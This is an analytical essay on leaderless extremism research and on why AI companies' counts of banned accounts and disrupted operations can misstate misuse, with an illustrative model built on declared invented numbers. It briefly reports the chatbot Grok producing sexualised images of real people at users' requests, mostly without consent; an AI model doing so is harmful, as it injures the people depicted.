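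Sageman and Hoffman agreed on more than their quarrel suggested. Jihadica's *Smackdown! Sageman vs. Hoffman* notes that both accepted that some local groups had no operational connection to al-Qaeda, and both believed its leadership was alive in Pakistan. They differed mainly over how strong that leadership was and how it related to people who fought in its name. Tucker (2010), in *Jihad Dramatically Transformed*, questioned a different part of Sageman's thesis, the claim that the internet was transforming how terrorists interact.

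The London bombings of July 2005 show why this was hard to settle. Joosse lists them among the main attacks by Sageman's third wave, while Hoffman listed them among those that al-Qaeda's leaders had directed. Scholars who agreed on every fact about the bombers' journey to London could still have classified the attack differently, depending on what they knew about contacts in Pakistan.

Al-Qaeda's leaders also disagreed about which groups should belong to it. After US forces killed bin Laden in 2011, they took about 6,000 documents from his house. In the letters that the US government released, some senior figures wanted to disown groups that used al-Qaeda's name without consulting them, while others wanted to bring those groups in. Bin Laden wanted to keep in touch with such groups and urge restraint, without formally uniting with them. He sent the North African branch detailed advice, including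 a suggestion to plant trees to hide from aircraft, but refused to let al-Shabaab in Somalia use the name. Al-Qaeda in those years was partly an organisation and partly a label, and Sageman and Hoffman had each described part of it.

Hoffman later softened his position. His 1998 definition of terrorism required an organisation with a chain of command, so it excluded attacks by individuals acting outside one. But after Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, Hoffman said that al-Qaeda's new strategy was to motivate such individuals.

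### How alone lone actors are

The term "lone wolf" suggests a capable attacker whom nobody sees coming. The evidence mostly contradicts this. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert, in *Bombing Alone* (2014), used public sources to study 119 people who had carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism. They recorded what each person had done beforehand and who had known about it:

| What the researchers found | Share of the 119 cases |
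|---|---|
| Others knew of the person's commitment to an extremist ideology | 79% |
| The person had read literature from a wider movement | 68% |
| Family or friends knew that the person intended to commit terrorism | 64% |
| The person wrote letters or made public statements about their beliefs | 59% |
| Others had specific information about the planning or preparation | 58% |

These figures have biases in both directions. Some relatives may never have told a journalist what they knew, which would make the true shares higher. But a plot that police foil because a friend reported it is more likely to enter the data than one the plotter quietly abandoned, which would make lone actors look more talkative than they are. The study also can't show how many people said similar things and never hurt anybody, which is the most important number for anyone hoping to use such remarks as a warning.

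RUSI (2016) similarly found, in a separate set of cases, that lone actors often announced what they meant to do. It also found that 34% had noticeably changed their behaviour, including half of the religiously inspired attackers and 15% of the right-wing attackers.

A gap like that could distort a count badly. Suppose there are 100 religious attackers and 100 right-wing ones, and the police find only those whose behaviour has changed. They would find 50 religious attackers and 15 right-wing ones, and would report that 77% of attackers were religious when the true figure was 50%. The strong claim about enforcement counts relies on the same mechanism, except that detection varies with group membership rather than motive.

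Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues (2019) draw on a three-year research project in *End of the Lone Wolf* to argue that the lone wolf category needs rethinking. They found that ties to radical circles, online and offline, were critical to how lone actors acquired and kept the motive and ability to attack, and that most of these actors were neither stealthy nor highly capable.

In 64% of Gill's cases, family or friends knew of the lone actor's intention, which weakens any claim that lone actors are undetectable. But they can still be missing from official lists, because the people who know may not tell the authorities. A sister who hears a threat, for example, may not believe it or may not want to report her brother.

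### When the cause fades too

All of these studies assume that attackers have a cause, even if they found it by themselves. In some of the violence of 2025 and 2026, a cause is hard to identify. Researchers call this violence nihilistic because the attackers seem to want destruction, or fame among other admirers of destruction, more than any political result. The True Crime Community, the online fandom that ISD has linked to school attacks in 15 countries, has no programme and nothing like membership.

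Of the four things that replace orders, the political story has mostly gone, while imitation and the audience have become more important. The accused Indonesian school bomber referred on his replica rifles to massacres that had no single ideology behind them, but other people in the fandom would recognise all of them.

Participants in a related network, 764, coerce children online into harming themselves or producing sexual images, and gain status by collecting the recordings. Police arrested its founder, a Texas teenager, in 2021, and he later received an 80-year prison sentence, but other people kept using the network's name and methods. 764 still isn't leaderless in Beam's sense, since its chat groups often have administrators.

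Links to such communities can be even harder to judge than links to al-Qaeda. Investigators often have to work from usernames, symbols and old posts. A boy who writes a killer's name on a toy gun may have spent two years in a chat group, or he may have copied the idea from a video that afternoon. A database of attacks would record both cases in much the same way.

### What a count does with loose ties

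A list of attackers reveals little about how attacks were organised, as two cases from late 2009 show. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day. He was alone on the plane, but there is evidence that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen had organised the attack. Hasan, the Fort Hood gunman, had exchanged emails with Anwar al-Awlaki, a preacher based in Yemen, who by one account paid him little attention. Both men would appear on such a list as a lone attacker with a link to Yemen. Arresting the planners might have prevented the airliner attack, but it is much less clear that it would have prevented the Fort Hood shooting.

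AI companies face the same difficulty when they sort accounts into operations. If two accounts send similar requests in a similar order, one team may be running both, or the users may be strangers who read the same guide. A company that groups accounts by shared habits could count those strangers as one operation. Its counts could therefore overstate organisation as well as miss people who act alone.

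Counting actors can also miss people who influence others without directing them. Suppose a man publishes a guide to making fake nude images, and three of its thousand readers use it on classmates. Those three misused a company's AI model, but the guide's author may never have used that company's product. He gave no instructions to anyone in particular, so it would be wrong to call the four a group. But a count of three leaves out the person whose guide made the other cases possible. Banning the three would also leave the guide online for the next reader, just as arresting people who had followed the ELF's manual left the manual usable.

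Enforcement can make the number of groups a less reliable measure of the threat. *Leaderless Resistance*, published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, argues that extremists were pushed into working alone because the authorities quickly infiltrated and dismantled the groups they formed, such as the neo-Nazi networks Atomwaffen and The Base. That pressure is real, but ASIS goes too far in saying that extremists of every ideology have adopted the leaderless model, since much of al-Qaeda remained organised. An agency could dismantle more groups each year while a growing share of the remaining danger came from people who had learned not to join one. The next section compares groups with attacks, which bears on whether this has happened.

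### Where AI misuse is different

The comparison with AI misuse works best for material that people pass around. Islamic State supporters have shared Arabic guides to using AI content generators securely, and far-right propagandists have circulated advice on making AI images that get past moderators. Banning one reader doesn't stop a guide from circulating, and others can use it without speaking to each other or being told when to start.

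The comparison with leaderless extremism works less well for motives. A romance scammer wants money and has good reason to avoid an audience. A pupil who makes a deepfake of a classmate may want to impress his friends, but he isn't part of a movement and doesn't need a story about who is to blame for society's problems. Research on fraud and bullying is probably a better guide to such people than research on terrorism. Still, like leaderless extremists, many of them do similar things with similar tools, and arresting one does not stop the rest.

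The largest differences concern what the authorities can see and change. Varga (2026) argues in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* that the usual means of detection miss conversations with chatbots, because police cannot monitor them as they monitor public forums, and friends and teachers never hear them. Many of the lone actors Gill studied had told somebody. If some future attackers confide in a chatbot instead, the warnings relatives once received may reach only a company's servers.

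Varga concludes that counter-terrorism agencies have a serious gap. He also argues that chatbots may shape users' grievances as well as answer their questions, so stopping every extremist would not remove this influence. The second argument is weaker because all his examples are people who carried out or attempted attacks. Without a comparison group of users who had similar conversations and did nothing, we can't tell from them what the chatbot contributed. He says the cases do not prove a single causal pathway. He also founded a company whose product monitors conversations between people and AI, so he has a commercial interest in the gap he describes.

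The provider can scan every conversation on its own service, which makes the analogy with leaderless resistance much weaker. Beam wanted to leave the government nothing to infiltrate, but his advice is of little use to someone who types his plans into a provider's system. A provider that can read those plans can still make a bad decision about them. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI flagged and closed the future attacker's account without telling the police.

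A company can also change the model itself. Suppose 10,000 unconnected people are using a model to make sexual images of people they know. The company could try to find and ban them all, or it could retrain the model to refuse such requests. Retraining would take the ability away from everyone on the same day, including users the company had never noticed. Police could not have changed the ELF's manual this way, because each reader had his own copy.

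This power has limits, because people can reword a request or move to a model that they run themselves. A company also can't stop its model from writing love letters just because some of the people who ask for them are scammers. But where a change to the model does work, fewer people succeed in doing harm, and the company may have fewer reasons to ban anyone. The number of bans could then fall because safety had improved, and a reader who saw only that number might conclude that the company had stopped trying.

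### Would removing key people work anyway?

Most lone actors have ties to others, so one could argue that counts of disrupted groups and leaders are still the right metric. If a few organisers or propagandists supply the ideas and skills, removing them should reduce attacks by people they have never met.

Removing leaders has a mixed record even against organisations. Freeman (2014), in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting*, writes that for every success there are similar failures. Supporters of the policy cite groups such as the Kurdish PKK, the Real IRA and Germany's Red Army Faction, which collapsed or became less violent after losing a leader. All of these groups had leaders, so they are weak evidence about people who take no orders.

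The ELF is a better test, and it supports both sides. In January 2006, US prosecutors charged eleven members of a single cell, known as "the Family", with ELF arsons and attempted arsons committed between 1996 and 2001. Members of the cell also admitted to the 1998 fire at a ski resort in Vail, Colorado, which caused $12 million of damage, more than a quarter of the $43 million that the FBI attributed to the ELF from 1996 to 2002. One group of people who knew each other caused much of the damage from a movement that seemed to consist of scattered strangers, and catching them early would have made a large difference.

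But it would not have been enough, because by 2003 anyone could use the ELF's name and methods. In August of that year, two years after the last arson in the indictment, a fire destroyed an unfinished block of 206 apartments in San Diego. Joosse counts it as an ELF attack and puts the damage at roughly $50 million, more than the FBI's total for the whole earlier period.

It is true that leaderless harm can be concentrated, and nobody should assume otherwise without checking. But this objection is weaker as a defence of the counts. A tally of groups would have recorded the Family as one cell, the same as three Long Island teenagers who pleaded guilty to arson conspiracy in 2001, without showing which of the two deserved more of the FBI's time.

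The same is true of AI. The maker of a deepfake app may supply thousands of unconnected teenagers. Shutting down the app could prevent more harm than banning a thousand of its customers, yet it would add only one to a count of disrupted operations. The count would then understate what the company or the police had achieved. How long the benefit lasted would depend on how soon another developer copied the app.

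## Where counts of groups and counts of attacks diverge

Comparing two long-running American data series gives a rough check on whether attacks rise and fall with the number of organised groups. The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights organisation, has published a yearly count of hate groups since 1990, and the FBI compiles hate crime reports from police forces.

### Hate groups and hate crimes since 2010

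SPLC's *Methodology* (2020) defines a hate group as an organisation whose principles, statements or activities malign a whole class of people, typically for characteristics they cannot change. The group need not have done anything violent. Counts of hate groups therefore measure organisation, not how often people commit hate crimes, which are offences such as assault or vandalism motivated wholly or partly by bias.

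*The Year in Hate & Extremism 2021* (Miller and Carroll Rivas, 2022) charts the SPLC's count up to 2021, and later SPLC reports extend the series. The FBI figures for 2020 and 2021 are revised totals.

| Year | Hate groups (SPLC) | Hate-crime incidents (FBI) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,002 | 6,628 |
| 2014 | 784 | 5,479 |
| 2018 | 1,020 | 7,120 |
| 2019 | 940 | 7,314 |
| 2020 | 838 | 8,263 |
| 2021 | 733 | 10,840 |
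| 2022 | 523 | 11,634 |
| 2023 | 595 | 11,862 |
| 2024 | 533 | 11,679 |
| 2025 | 556 | 10,881 |

The number of groups and the number of hate crime incidents both fell between 2010 and 2014, groups by 22% and incidents by 17%, and both rose by 30% between 2014 and 2018. Over the next four years, the number of groups fell by almost half while incidents rose by 63%. The number of groups would therefore have been a very poor guide to hate crime after 2018, even though the earlier figures made it a reasonable one to use.

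A general rise in crime does not explain the early part of this increase. *Hate Crime Recorded by Law Enforcement, 2010–2019* (Smith, 2021) reports that hate crime rose 10% over the decade while all reported crime fell 22%.

In 2025, the latest year, the SPLC's count of hate groups rose by 4% while the FBI's hate-crime total fell by 7%. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* reports 556 hate groups, up from 533 the year before, and 707 antigovernment groups, down from 838. Axios' *SPLC report* (2026) gives the combined total, which fell by 8%, from 1,371 to 1,263. The trend therefore depends on whether one includes antigovernment groups, which regard the federal government as tyrannical and account for the whole fall.

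### How the SPLC explains a falling count

The SPLC rarely treats a fall in its count as good news. When the number of hate groups dropped from 939 to 784 in 2014, it credited a stronger economy and police crackdowns. But it also thought that extremists were leaving groups for the anonymity of the internet, and that some violent extremists were choosing to act alone or in tiny cells. More than half of the fall came from Ku Klux Klan chapters, many of which had apparently gone underground without disbanding. The SPLC conceded that the number of groups might be becoming a less accurate measure of the movement.

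The SPLC gave similar reasons for 2020 in *The Year in Hate and Extremism* (2021). It said white nationalist and neo-Nazi groups were becoming more diffuse and harder to count as they moved to encrypted platforms, and that Covid had stopped some groups from meeting. The Klan was down to 25 chapters from a usual 150 or so.

A year later, Miller and Carroll Rivas gave a different explanation, arguing that extremist ideas now circulated so openly in mainstream politics that their supporters had less need of fringe groups. The SPLC gave much the same reason for the 2024 fall (Tang, *Hate groups in the US decline but their influence grows, report shows*, Associated Press). Discussing the 2025 figures, Carroll Rivas told the public radio station WBHM that it is hard to sell a message about a tyrannical government to people who support that government's policies (*SPLC's latest 'Year in Hate' report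 details shift 'From Extreme to Establishment'*, 2026).

These explanations have different implications for leaderless violence. Someone who leaves a neo-Nazi group to post anonymously and plan an attack alone fits the leaderless pattern, but someone who leaves because a political party has taken up his cause has moved from a small organisation to a large one.

The evidence is also mixed on whether groups shrink when they have allies in power. Hankes and Janik (2021), in *The Year in Hate and Extremism*, describe this as the usual pattern but say that Donald Trump's first term was an exception, with hate groups reaching a record in 2018. The pattern fits antigovernment groups somewhat better, since they peaked at 1,360 under Barack Obama and dwindled under Trump. But they fell again, to 488, in Joe Biden's first year.

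A larger problem is that the SPLC can interpret almost any count as a sign of growing danger. SPLC (2009) attributed the rise to 926 groups in 2008 to immigration fears, a failing economy and Obama's election campaign. When numbers fall, the SPLC suggests that extremists have gone online or into government. Each explanation may be right for its year. But if the SPLC treats both rises and falls as signs of danger, the count can never show that the threat has receded, and readers need other evidence to judge whether it has.

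In 2025 the SPLC recorded 331 incidents of hateful flyering in Florida, a 92% increase, and 199 in Georgia, up by 122, although Georgia had 15 fewer groups than in 2024. Louisiana had 69 fewer incidents than the year before. Flyers are weak evidence of leaderless activity, however, because organised groups distribute many of them. The Florida and Georgia figures could mean that fewer groups were distributing flyers more often.

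### What is wrong with each series

The SPLC counts each chapter of an organisation separately because it sees chapters as a sign of reach, so a decision about one organisation can change the total substantially. Its count of antigovernment groups rose by 44% in 2022, even though its count of militias fell from 92 to 61. VOA's *Even as Militias Disbanded, Anti-Government Groups Surged in US* reports that an SPLC analyst attributed the rise mainly to the decision to list Moms for Liberty, a conservative parents' organisation, and 11 similar groups. Reason's *The SPLC Is Massively Overcounting 'Hate' Groups* says that Moms for Liberty chapters made up 28 of the 89 groups on the SPLC's Florida map that year.

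The mix of groups in the hate-group series has also changed. Black separatist chapters rose from 113 to 180 in 2015, accounting for 67 of the 108 groups the SPLC added to its total that year. In its 2020 report, the SPLC abolished the category and said it would move its groups to others, such as antisemitism. So part of the 30% rise in both series between 2014 and 2018 came from groups that had little to do with the white nationalists most readers would have had in mind.

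Some critics object to the whole list. Ryan Burge, a political scientist, told WBHM that putting groups that oppose gay marriage beside groups that want to eliminate Black people stretches the idea of hate too far. A federal indictment announced in April 2026 also accuses the SPLC of defrauding donors by secretly paying informants inside extremist groups. The SPLC denies the charges, which do not settle whether its count is accurate.

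The FBI's series has a different weakness because police forces choose whether to take part. Hankes and Janik note that in 2019, 86% of police agencies either reported no hate crimes or sent no data. The FBI asks agencies with nothing to report to file a "Zero Report", so that it can distinguish them from agencies that didn't respond. But according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), one incident or one Zero Report is enough to put an agency in the year's data, even if it sent nothing for the other months.

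Late or missing data can change the total considerably. The FBI first announced 7,759 incidents for 2020, the figure in Campus Safety's *FBI* (2021), and raised it to 8,263 after adding agencies in Ohio. The undercount was much larger the following year, because the FBI had moved to a new reporting system that many large police departments had not yet adopted. Its first total for 2021 was 7,262, which rose to 10,840 after it collected the missing data.

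A fairer comparison, using only agencies that reported in both years, shows that hate crime rose by about 12% from 2020 to 2021, while the published totals imply a rise of 31%. The SPLC's count of hate groups fell by 13% over the same period. Much of the apparent gap between the hate crime and hate group figures came from changes in reporting, but the two still moved in opposite directions. From 2024 to 2025, hate crime fell by 7.0% among the FBI's matched agencies, almost the same as in the published totals.

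### Why the gap does not prove that extremists went leaderless

The number of hate groups and the number of hate crimes can therefore diverge, and a government that judged its success by the number of groups would have been misled between 2018 and 2022. This does not show that people who would once have joined a group were now committing hate crimes on their own.

Many hate crimes never had much to do with groups. A man who shouts abuse at a neighbour and breaks her window may not be involved in politics. During the pandemic, some Americans attacked Asian people whom they blamed for Covid, which could have raised the FBI's total even if no extremist had left an organisation. Victims may also have become more willing to report crimes to the police, which only surveys of victims can test. Meanwhile, the collapse of the Klan would have lowered the number of groups whatever else was happening.

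To show that leaderless organisation caused the gap, researchers would need to know who the offenders were. The explanation would be much stronger if the share of offenders with ties to a group had fallen while the share who had picked up the same ideas online had risen. The FBI's published totals don't include either share. Terrorism databases come closer because their compilers try to identify who was behind each attack.

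### Attacks with no named group

The SPLC examined 63 domestic terrorism incidents in the United States from 2009 onwards. In 90% of the incidents, one or two people were responsible. A named organisation planned and carried out only one, the 2011 murder of two people by FEAR, a Georgia antigovernment group.

The category "not the work of a named organisation" covers people with very different histories. In April 2014 Frazier Glenn Miller murdered three people in Kansas whom he wrongly took to be Jewish. He acted alone, but he had led a Klan organisation in the 1980s. An attack like his is weak evidence on whether people can become dangerous without groups.

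The Global Terrorism Database, which University of Maryland researchers compile from news reports, lists 181,691 attacks worldwide from 1970 to 2017. About 46% have no known perpetrator. That share was larger in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1980s, and the attacks in Iraq explain the increase better than a shift to leaderless terrorism does. Iraq had nearly 25,000 of the attacks, most with no named perpetrator. Many were bombings in a war between organised armed groups that saw no advantage in claiming them.

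The database's coding rules only partly separate attacks by unknown groups from attacks by people who belong to no group. For attacks since 1997, coders can mark the perpetrator as an unaffiliated individual, but only when someone has identified him. If a man with no ties to any group burns down a mosque and the police never identify him, his attack is recorded as "unknown", along with those of organised groups that did not claim responsibility.

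The evidence for a shift is better in Western countries. Organisations such as the IRA in Northern Ireland and ETA in Spain carried out much of the terrorism of the 1970s and 1980s. The *Global Terrorism Index 2025*, from the Institute for Economics & Peace, attributes 93% of fatal attacks in the West over the previous five years to lone actors. That figure excludes non-fatal attacks, and a few attacks can change it considerably. But together with the SPLC's 63 incidents and Europol's figures for 2025, it makes it hard to argue that a list of organisations would identify most of today's attackers in the West.

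Whether an unaffiliated attack counts at all depends on the rules of each dataset:

| Count | What an attack by someone in no group adds |
|---|---|
| SPLC hate groups | Nothing, because the SPLC lists only organisations |
| FBI hate crimes | One incident, if police find a bias motive and report it |
| Global Terrorism Database | One attack, if coders judge that it meets the definition of terrorism |

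Dylann Roof, who killed nine people at a Black church in Charleston in 2015, belonged to no hate group, although the SPLC says that a white nationalist group's ideas inspired him. His massacre added nothing to the SPLC's count of hate groups. The FBI's main total counts incidents, so a massacre adds no more to it than a broken window does.

A lone attacker's motive is harder to judge because there is no organisation whose aims could settle it. The Global Terrorism Database requires an attack to meet at least two of three criteria: it had a political, economic, religious or social goal; the attacker meant to coerce, intimidate or send a message to a wider audience; and it fell outside legitimate warfare. Its compilers included the 2017 shooting at a Las Vegas music festival and attributed it to antigovernment extremism, but the FBI's behavioural analysts found no single clear motive. Whether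 an attack of that size is counted can change a country's terrorism death toll for the year, and motive is similarly hard to judge in the nihilistic attacks of 2025 and 2026.

### Counting online clusters

The SPLC does not count groups or activism that exist only online, because one person with a website can pose as a large group. But this rule excludes places such as Stormfront, a white supremacist forum that had nearly 300,000 registered users by early 2015. The SPLC had found that the forum's registered users murdered close to 100 people in five years. One user, Anders Breivik, committed most of those murders, killing 77 people in Norway in 2011.

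For *New online ecology of adversarial aggregates* (*Science*, 2016), the physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues studied supporters of Islamic State on VKontakte, a Russian social network similar to Facebook. They counted "aggregates", online groups that people joined by following a page, as a unit between the individual and the organisation. Over eight months of 2015, they tracked 196 of these groups, with 108,086 followers between them. The groups had no common leadership. When moderators shut one down, its members often regrouped under another name, and some groups hid themselves from public view for a while.

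Johnson and colleagues explained the sizes of these groups with a model in which clusters of users gradually merge and occasionally break up, as when a moderator closes a page. The model produces many small clusters and a few very large ones, which roughly matched the data. It also implies that closing small clusters early can prevent large ones from forming. The researchers argued that watching a few hundred clusters would be more practical than watching millions of individuals.

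The researchers also looked at whether clusters could give warning of violence. New pro-Islamic State groups appeared online at an accelerating rate before the organisation's assault on the Syrian town of Kobane in September 2014, and online groups built up in a similar way before mass protests in Brazil in 2013. Two cases are too few to establish a forecasting method, especially since the researchers chose them after the events. They would also need to know how often such a build-up was followed by no violence or protest. Kobane is also a poor test of leaderless violence, since an army with commanders carried out the assault. The fit to cluster sizes is limited evidence for any one explanation, because quite different processes can produce the same mixture of many small groups and a few large ones.

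Johnson's team extended the approach to several platforms in *Hidden resilience and adaptive dynamics of the global online hate ecology* (*Nature*, 2019). They mapped links between hate clusters on Facebook, VKontakte and elsewhere, and found that these let users move between platforms and return after a ban. When Ukraine banned VKontakte, for instance, some Ku Klux Klan supporters there reappeared on Facebook with the group's name in Cyrillic, which made it harder for English-language filters to find them. In the team's model, a platform that policed hate on its own could push users into unpoliced places and make the overall problem worse.

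The 2019 study proposed several remedies, such as banning small clusters before large ones and banning a small random sample of users. The researchers based these on simulations and had not tried them on a working platform. They also measured how well hate communities survived, not how many people those communities hurt. The two studies do establish that a platform can remove thousands of accounts and leave the network that connects them largely intact. An AI company is less able to notice this than a social network is, because the links between its users are usually on other services.

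### Attacks that make other attacks more likely

Unconnected attackers can still affect each other through the news. Statisticians model this as a self-exciting process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another, as an earthquake does with aftershocks.

In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, Sherry Towers and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to records of American mass killings, in which at least four people died, and of school shootings. For each type of attack, they compared a model in which attacks happened independently at a background rate with one in which each attack also temporarily raised the chance of more. The second model fitted significantly better for school shootings and for mass killings with guns. The increased risk lasted 13 days on average. Each mass killing with a gun led to at least 0.30 further ones, and each school shooting to at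 least 0.22.

A figure of 0.30 can add more than 30% to the number of attacks, because the extra attacks can prompt others. If 100 people attacked without being influenced by a recent case, their attacks would prompt 30 more, which would prompt another 9, and so on, for a total of about 143. Nearly a third of all the attacks would be responses to earlier ones, even if no attacker had ever spoken to another.

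Towers and colleagues found no such effect for shootings in which at least three people were hit but fewer than four died. They suggested that such shootings are so common that most get only local coverage. That explanation would make sense if national news spread the contagion, but they did not measure coverage.

Later studies cast doubt on the result. Lankford and Tomek (2018), in *Mass Killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, found that the timing of such killings was consistent with chance, since random events also cluster. Fox, Sanders and colleagues (2021) measured both news coverage and attacks in *The Contagion of Mass Shootings*. They found that shootings strongly increased coverage, but coverage had little short-term effect on the number of shootings. This appeared to rule out strong contagion of the kind Towers had reported. Their study used a narrower set of public shootings,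 so it does not directly contradict Towers, but it makes the figure of 0.30 unwise to rely on.

None of these studies tests for slow imitation. If a teenager spends two years reading about a massacre from before he was born, as members of the True Crime Community may do, and then carries out an attack, that attack would look independent in a model that searches for effects over a couple of weeks. The evidence for slow imitation comes from what attackers wrote and wore, and statistics on timing can neither confirm nor refute it.

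If AI misuse is contagious, stopping one person could also prevent others from copying him. Suppose a pupil makes a deepfake of a classmate, and three others at the school copy him within two weeks. An app maker that bans all four adds four to its ban count, while one that stops the first pupil might add only one and prevent the other three cases. To detect this pattern, a researcher would need the date and rough location of each case, which a six-month worldwide ban total doesn't include.

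## A numerical model of what the counts miss

A ban count can fall while the number of people misusing an AI model more than doubles. For that to happen, misuse has to shift from groups to individuals, and the company has to be much better at finding groups than individuals. The numerical model below illustrates this with invented numbers, because AI companies don't publish enough data to use real ones.

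### Two years of bans

Suppose every harmful account has a 5% chance of triggering a flag during the year, and a single flag leads investigators to the whole of any network the account belongs to. A network of 50 accounts escapes only if none of them triggers a flag, which has a probability of 0.95^50, or about 8%. The company therefore has about a 92% chance of finding the network, but only a 5% chance of finding an isolated user.

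Between year one and year two, half the networks disappear and the number of isolated users quadruples. Each person has one account.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Networks of 50 accounts | 40 | 20 |
| Isolated users | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| All harmful users | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Expected bans of network accounts | 1,846 | 923 |
| Expected bans of isolated users | 100 | 400 |
| Expected bans in total | 1,946 | 1,323 |

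Bans fall by 32% while the number of harmful users rises by 125%. A count of disrupted operations would fall from about 37 to 18, which reflects the change in the networks reasonably well but leaves out harmful users outside them.

Bans fall in year two only if a network account is more than six times as likely to lead to a ban as an isolated user, because there are 1,000 fewer network accounts and 6,000 more isolated users. Here it is about 18 times as likely. The distortion is worst when detection is weak. A better detector that flagged 20% of accounts would find nearly every network, but a network account would then be only five times as likely to lead to a ban, so bans would rise by 8%, from 2,400 to 2,600.

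Insurers have used the same calculation for terrorism. Woo (2013), in *Testimony on Terrorism Insurance Risk Modeling*, told the US Congress that the authorities had a 26% chance of stopping a plot by one person, 78% for five people and 95% for ten. These figures are within a percentage point of 1 − 0.74^n, where n is the number of plotters. If the two-year example used 26% instead of 5%, bans would rise by 22%.

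Estimates of the chance per person vary widely. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a related formula to work out how long conspirators can keep a secret. From three exposed scandals, he calculated that each person's minimum chance of leaking the secret was between 4 and 245 in a million per year. Grimes modelled leaks by insiders and Woo modelled surveillance by intelligence agencies, so neither figure can be used as the chance that an AI company flags an account.

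### From bans to harm

A ban count also includes bans that prevent little or nothing. A fuller model needs these quantities for each type of user, here network accounts and isolated users:

- *n*, the number of harmful users
- *d*, the chance that the company bans one of them
- *h*, the harm each would do in a year if nobody intervened
- *b*, the share of that harm done before the ban
- *r*, the share of the remaining harm that they do anyway, by opening another account or moving to another service

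*W* stands for wrongful bans and *R* for further bans of people who came back. Adding up over the types of user (Σ) gives:

Expected bans = *W* + *R* + Σ *nd*

Total harm if nobody intervened = Σ *nh*

Harm not prevented = Σ *nh*[1 − *d*(1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)]

If each user would do one unit of harm without a ban, bans come after half of it is done, and banned users still do a fifth of the rest, then each ban prevents 0.4 units (0.5 × 0.8). The 1,323 bans in year two would prevent about 529 of the 9,000 units.

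Wrongful bans could completely hide the fall in the count. If the company banned nobody by mistake in year one and 623 innocent people in year two, its total would stay at 1,946. Published error rates are rare, but Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of enforcement in the first half of 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so presumably about one action in 12 was a mistake. Those figures cover social media enforcement, and AI companies may do better or worse.

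The closest evidence on late bans comes from terrorism. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by START, a University of Maryland-based research consortium, examined 121 plots. Of the 114 with enough information, the authorities discovered 61 when the plotters first communicated their intent, but 30 only when the plotters were already carrying them out. Kaplan's *The economics behind detecting terror plots* explains that detection often comes late because plotters do more as an attack approaches, which gives investigators more to notice. Similarly, a romance scammer's account may look most suspicious once he starts asking for money.

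Returning users can add a lot to a total. Meta removed about 9,000 "assets", such as accounts and pages, belonging to one terrorist organisation that was trying to re-establish itself, according to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). Tools can also return after they are removed. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a 4chan board where people request and post AI-made sexual images of real people. Nearly all the sexual image models shared there came through one archive. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the archive's models at least once, but people could still download them.

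### When a few users do most of the harm

The two-year example unrealistically assumes that all harmful users do the same amount of harm. If each network account does 100 times as much harm as an isolated user, total harm falls from 202,000 units to 108,000, so the ban count correctly falls along with it. Total harm falls whenever a network account does more than six times as much harm as an isolated user. At a ratio of about 18, harm and bans both fall by 32%, because the company is also about 18 times as likely to ban a network account.

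A good defence of ban counts is that they will track total harm, even though they miss most isolated users, if a company's chance of catching someone is proportional to the harm that person does.

But total harm here means what people would have done without any bans. The harm that victims actually suffer can move in the opposite direction, even if every ban is immediate and permanent:

| Harm per network account (isolated user = 1) | Total harm, year one | Total harm, year two | Not prevented, year one | Not prevented, year two |
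|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 9,000 | 2,054 | 7,677 |
| 50 | 102,000 | 58,000 | 9,594 | 11,447 |
| 100 | 202,000 | 108,000 | 17,289 | 15,294 |

If a network account does 50 times as much harm as an isolated user, total harm falls by 43%, but the harm not prevented rises by 19%. The company was already stopping most of the harm the networks would have done, so halving the number of networks spares victims less harm than the extra 6,000 isolated users cause. The harm not prevented falls only if the ratio is above 74.

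The best direct evidence on concentration in AI misuse comes from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled public conversations in February and March 2026 and confirmed 1,526 in which Grok made a sexualised image of a person at a user's request. In all but 57, the user wrote about the person as someone else, so most were probably made without consent. They came from 839 users:

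| Users | Number | Share of the 1,526 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One case each | 669 | 44% |
| Two or more cases | 170 | 56% |
| The nine most active | 9 | 20% |

Banning the nine most active users in advance would have prevented a fifth of the cases. But even if X had banned every user immediately after their first confirmed image, 839 cases would have remained, or 55% of the total. The study probably understates how concentrated the cases were among users, because someone who made ten images could appear only once in a sample. It also counts cases without measuring how much each one hurt the person in it.

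On the 4chan board, Cui and colleagues found that 61 named posters supplied 21% of the sexual images and videos, and ten of them supplied about two-thirds of that share. Because about 91% of posts were anonymous, nobody can tell how concentrated the supply of the rest was. A much larger group made 16,876 requests for images in 41 days. How concentrated the harm looks depends partly on whether one counts the people who make the images or those who ask for them.

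Harm isn't always concentrated in a few accounts, either. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that most toxic posts on a social network of AI agents came from many moderately toxic accounts. An earlier study had found much the same for people.

None of these studies gives the ratio needed for the model, because a heavy user may not belong to a network. *Grok’d*, the Centre for Information Resilience's analysis of one hour of abusive requests on X in January 2026, found that prolific accounts made a substantial share of them. The 20 most active included accounts in Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia, Canada and Spain. They could have been working together, but nothing in the analysis suggests that they were.

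### When networks are harder to find

The 92% figure relies on three assumptions. Flags are independent of each other, one flag exposes the whole network, and organised users hide no better than anyone else. Relaxing any of them can change the direction of the count:

| Assumption | Chance of banning a network account | Bans, year one | Bans, year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 1,946 | 1,323 | −32% |
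| A filter flags all 50 accounts or none | 5% | 200 | 450 | +125% |
| A flag exposes a cell of ten | 40% | 903 | 801 | −11% |
| A flag exposes a cell of five | 23% | 552 | 626 | +13% |
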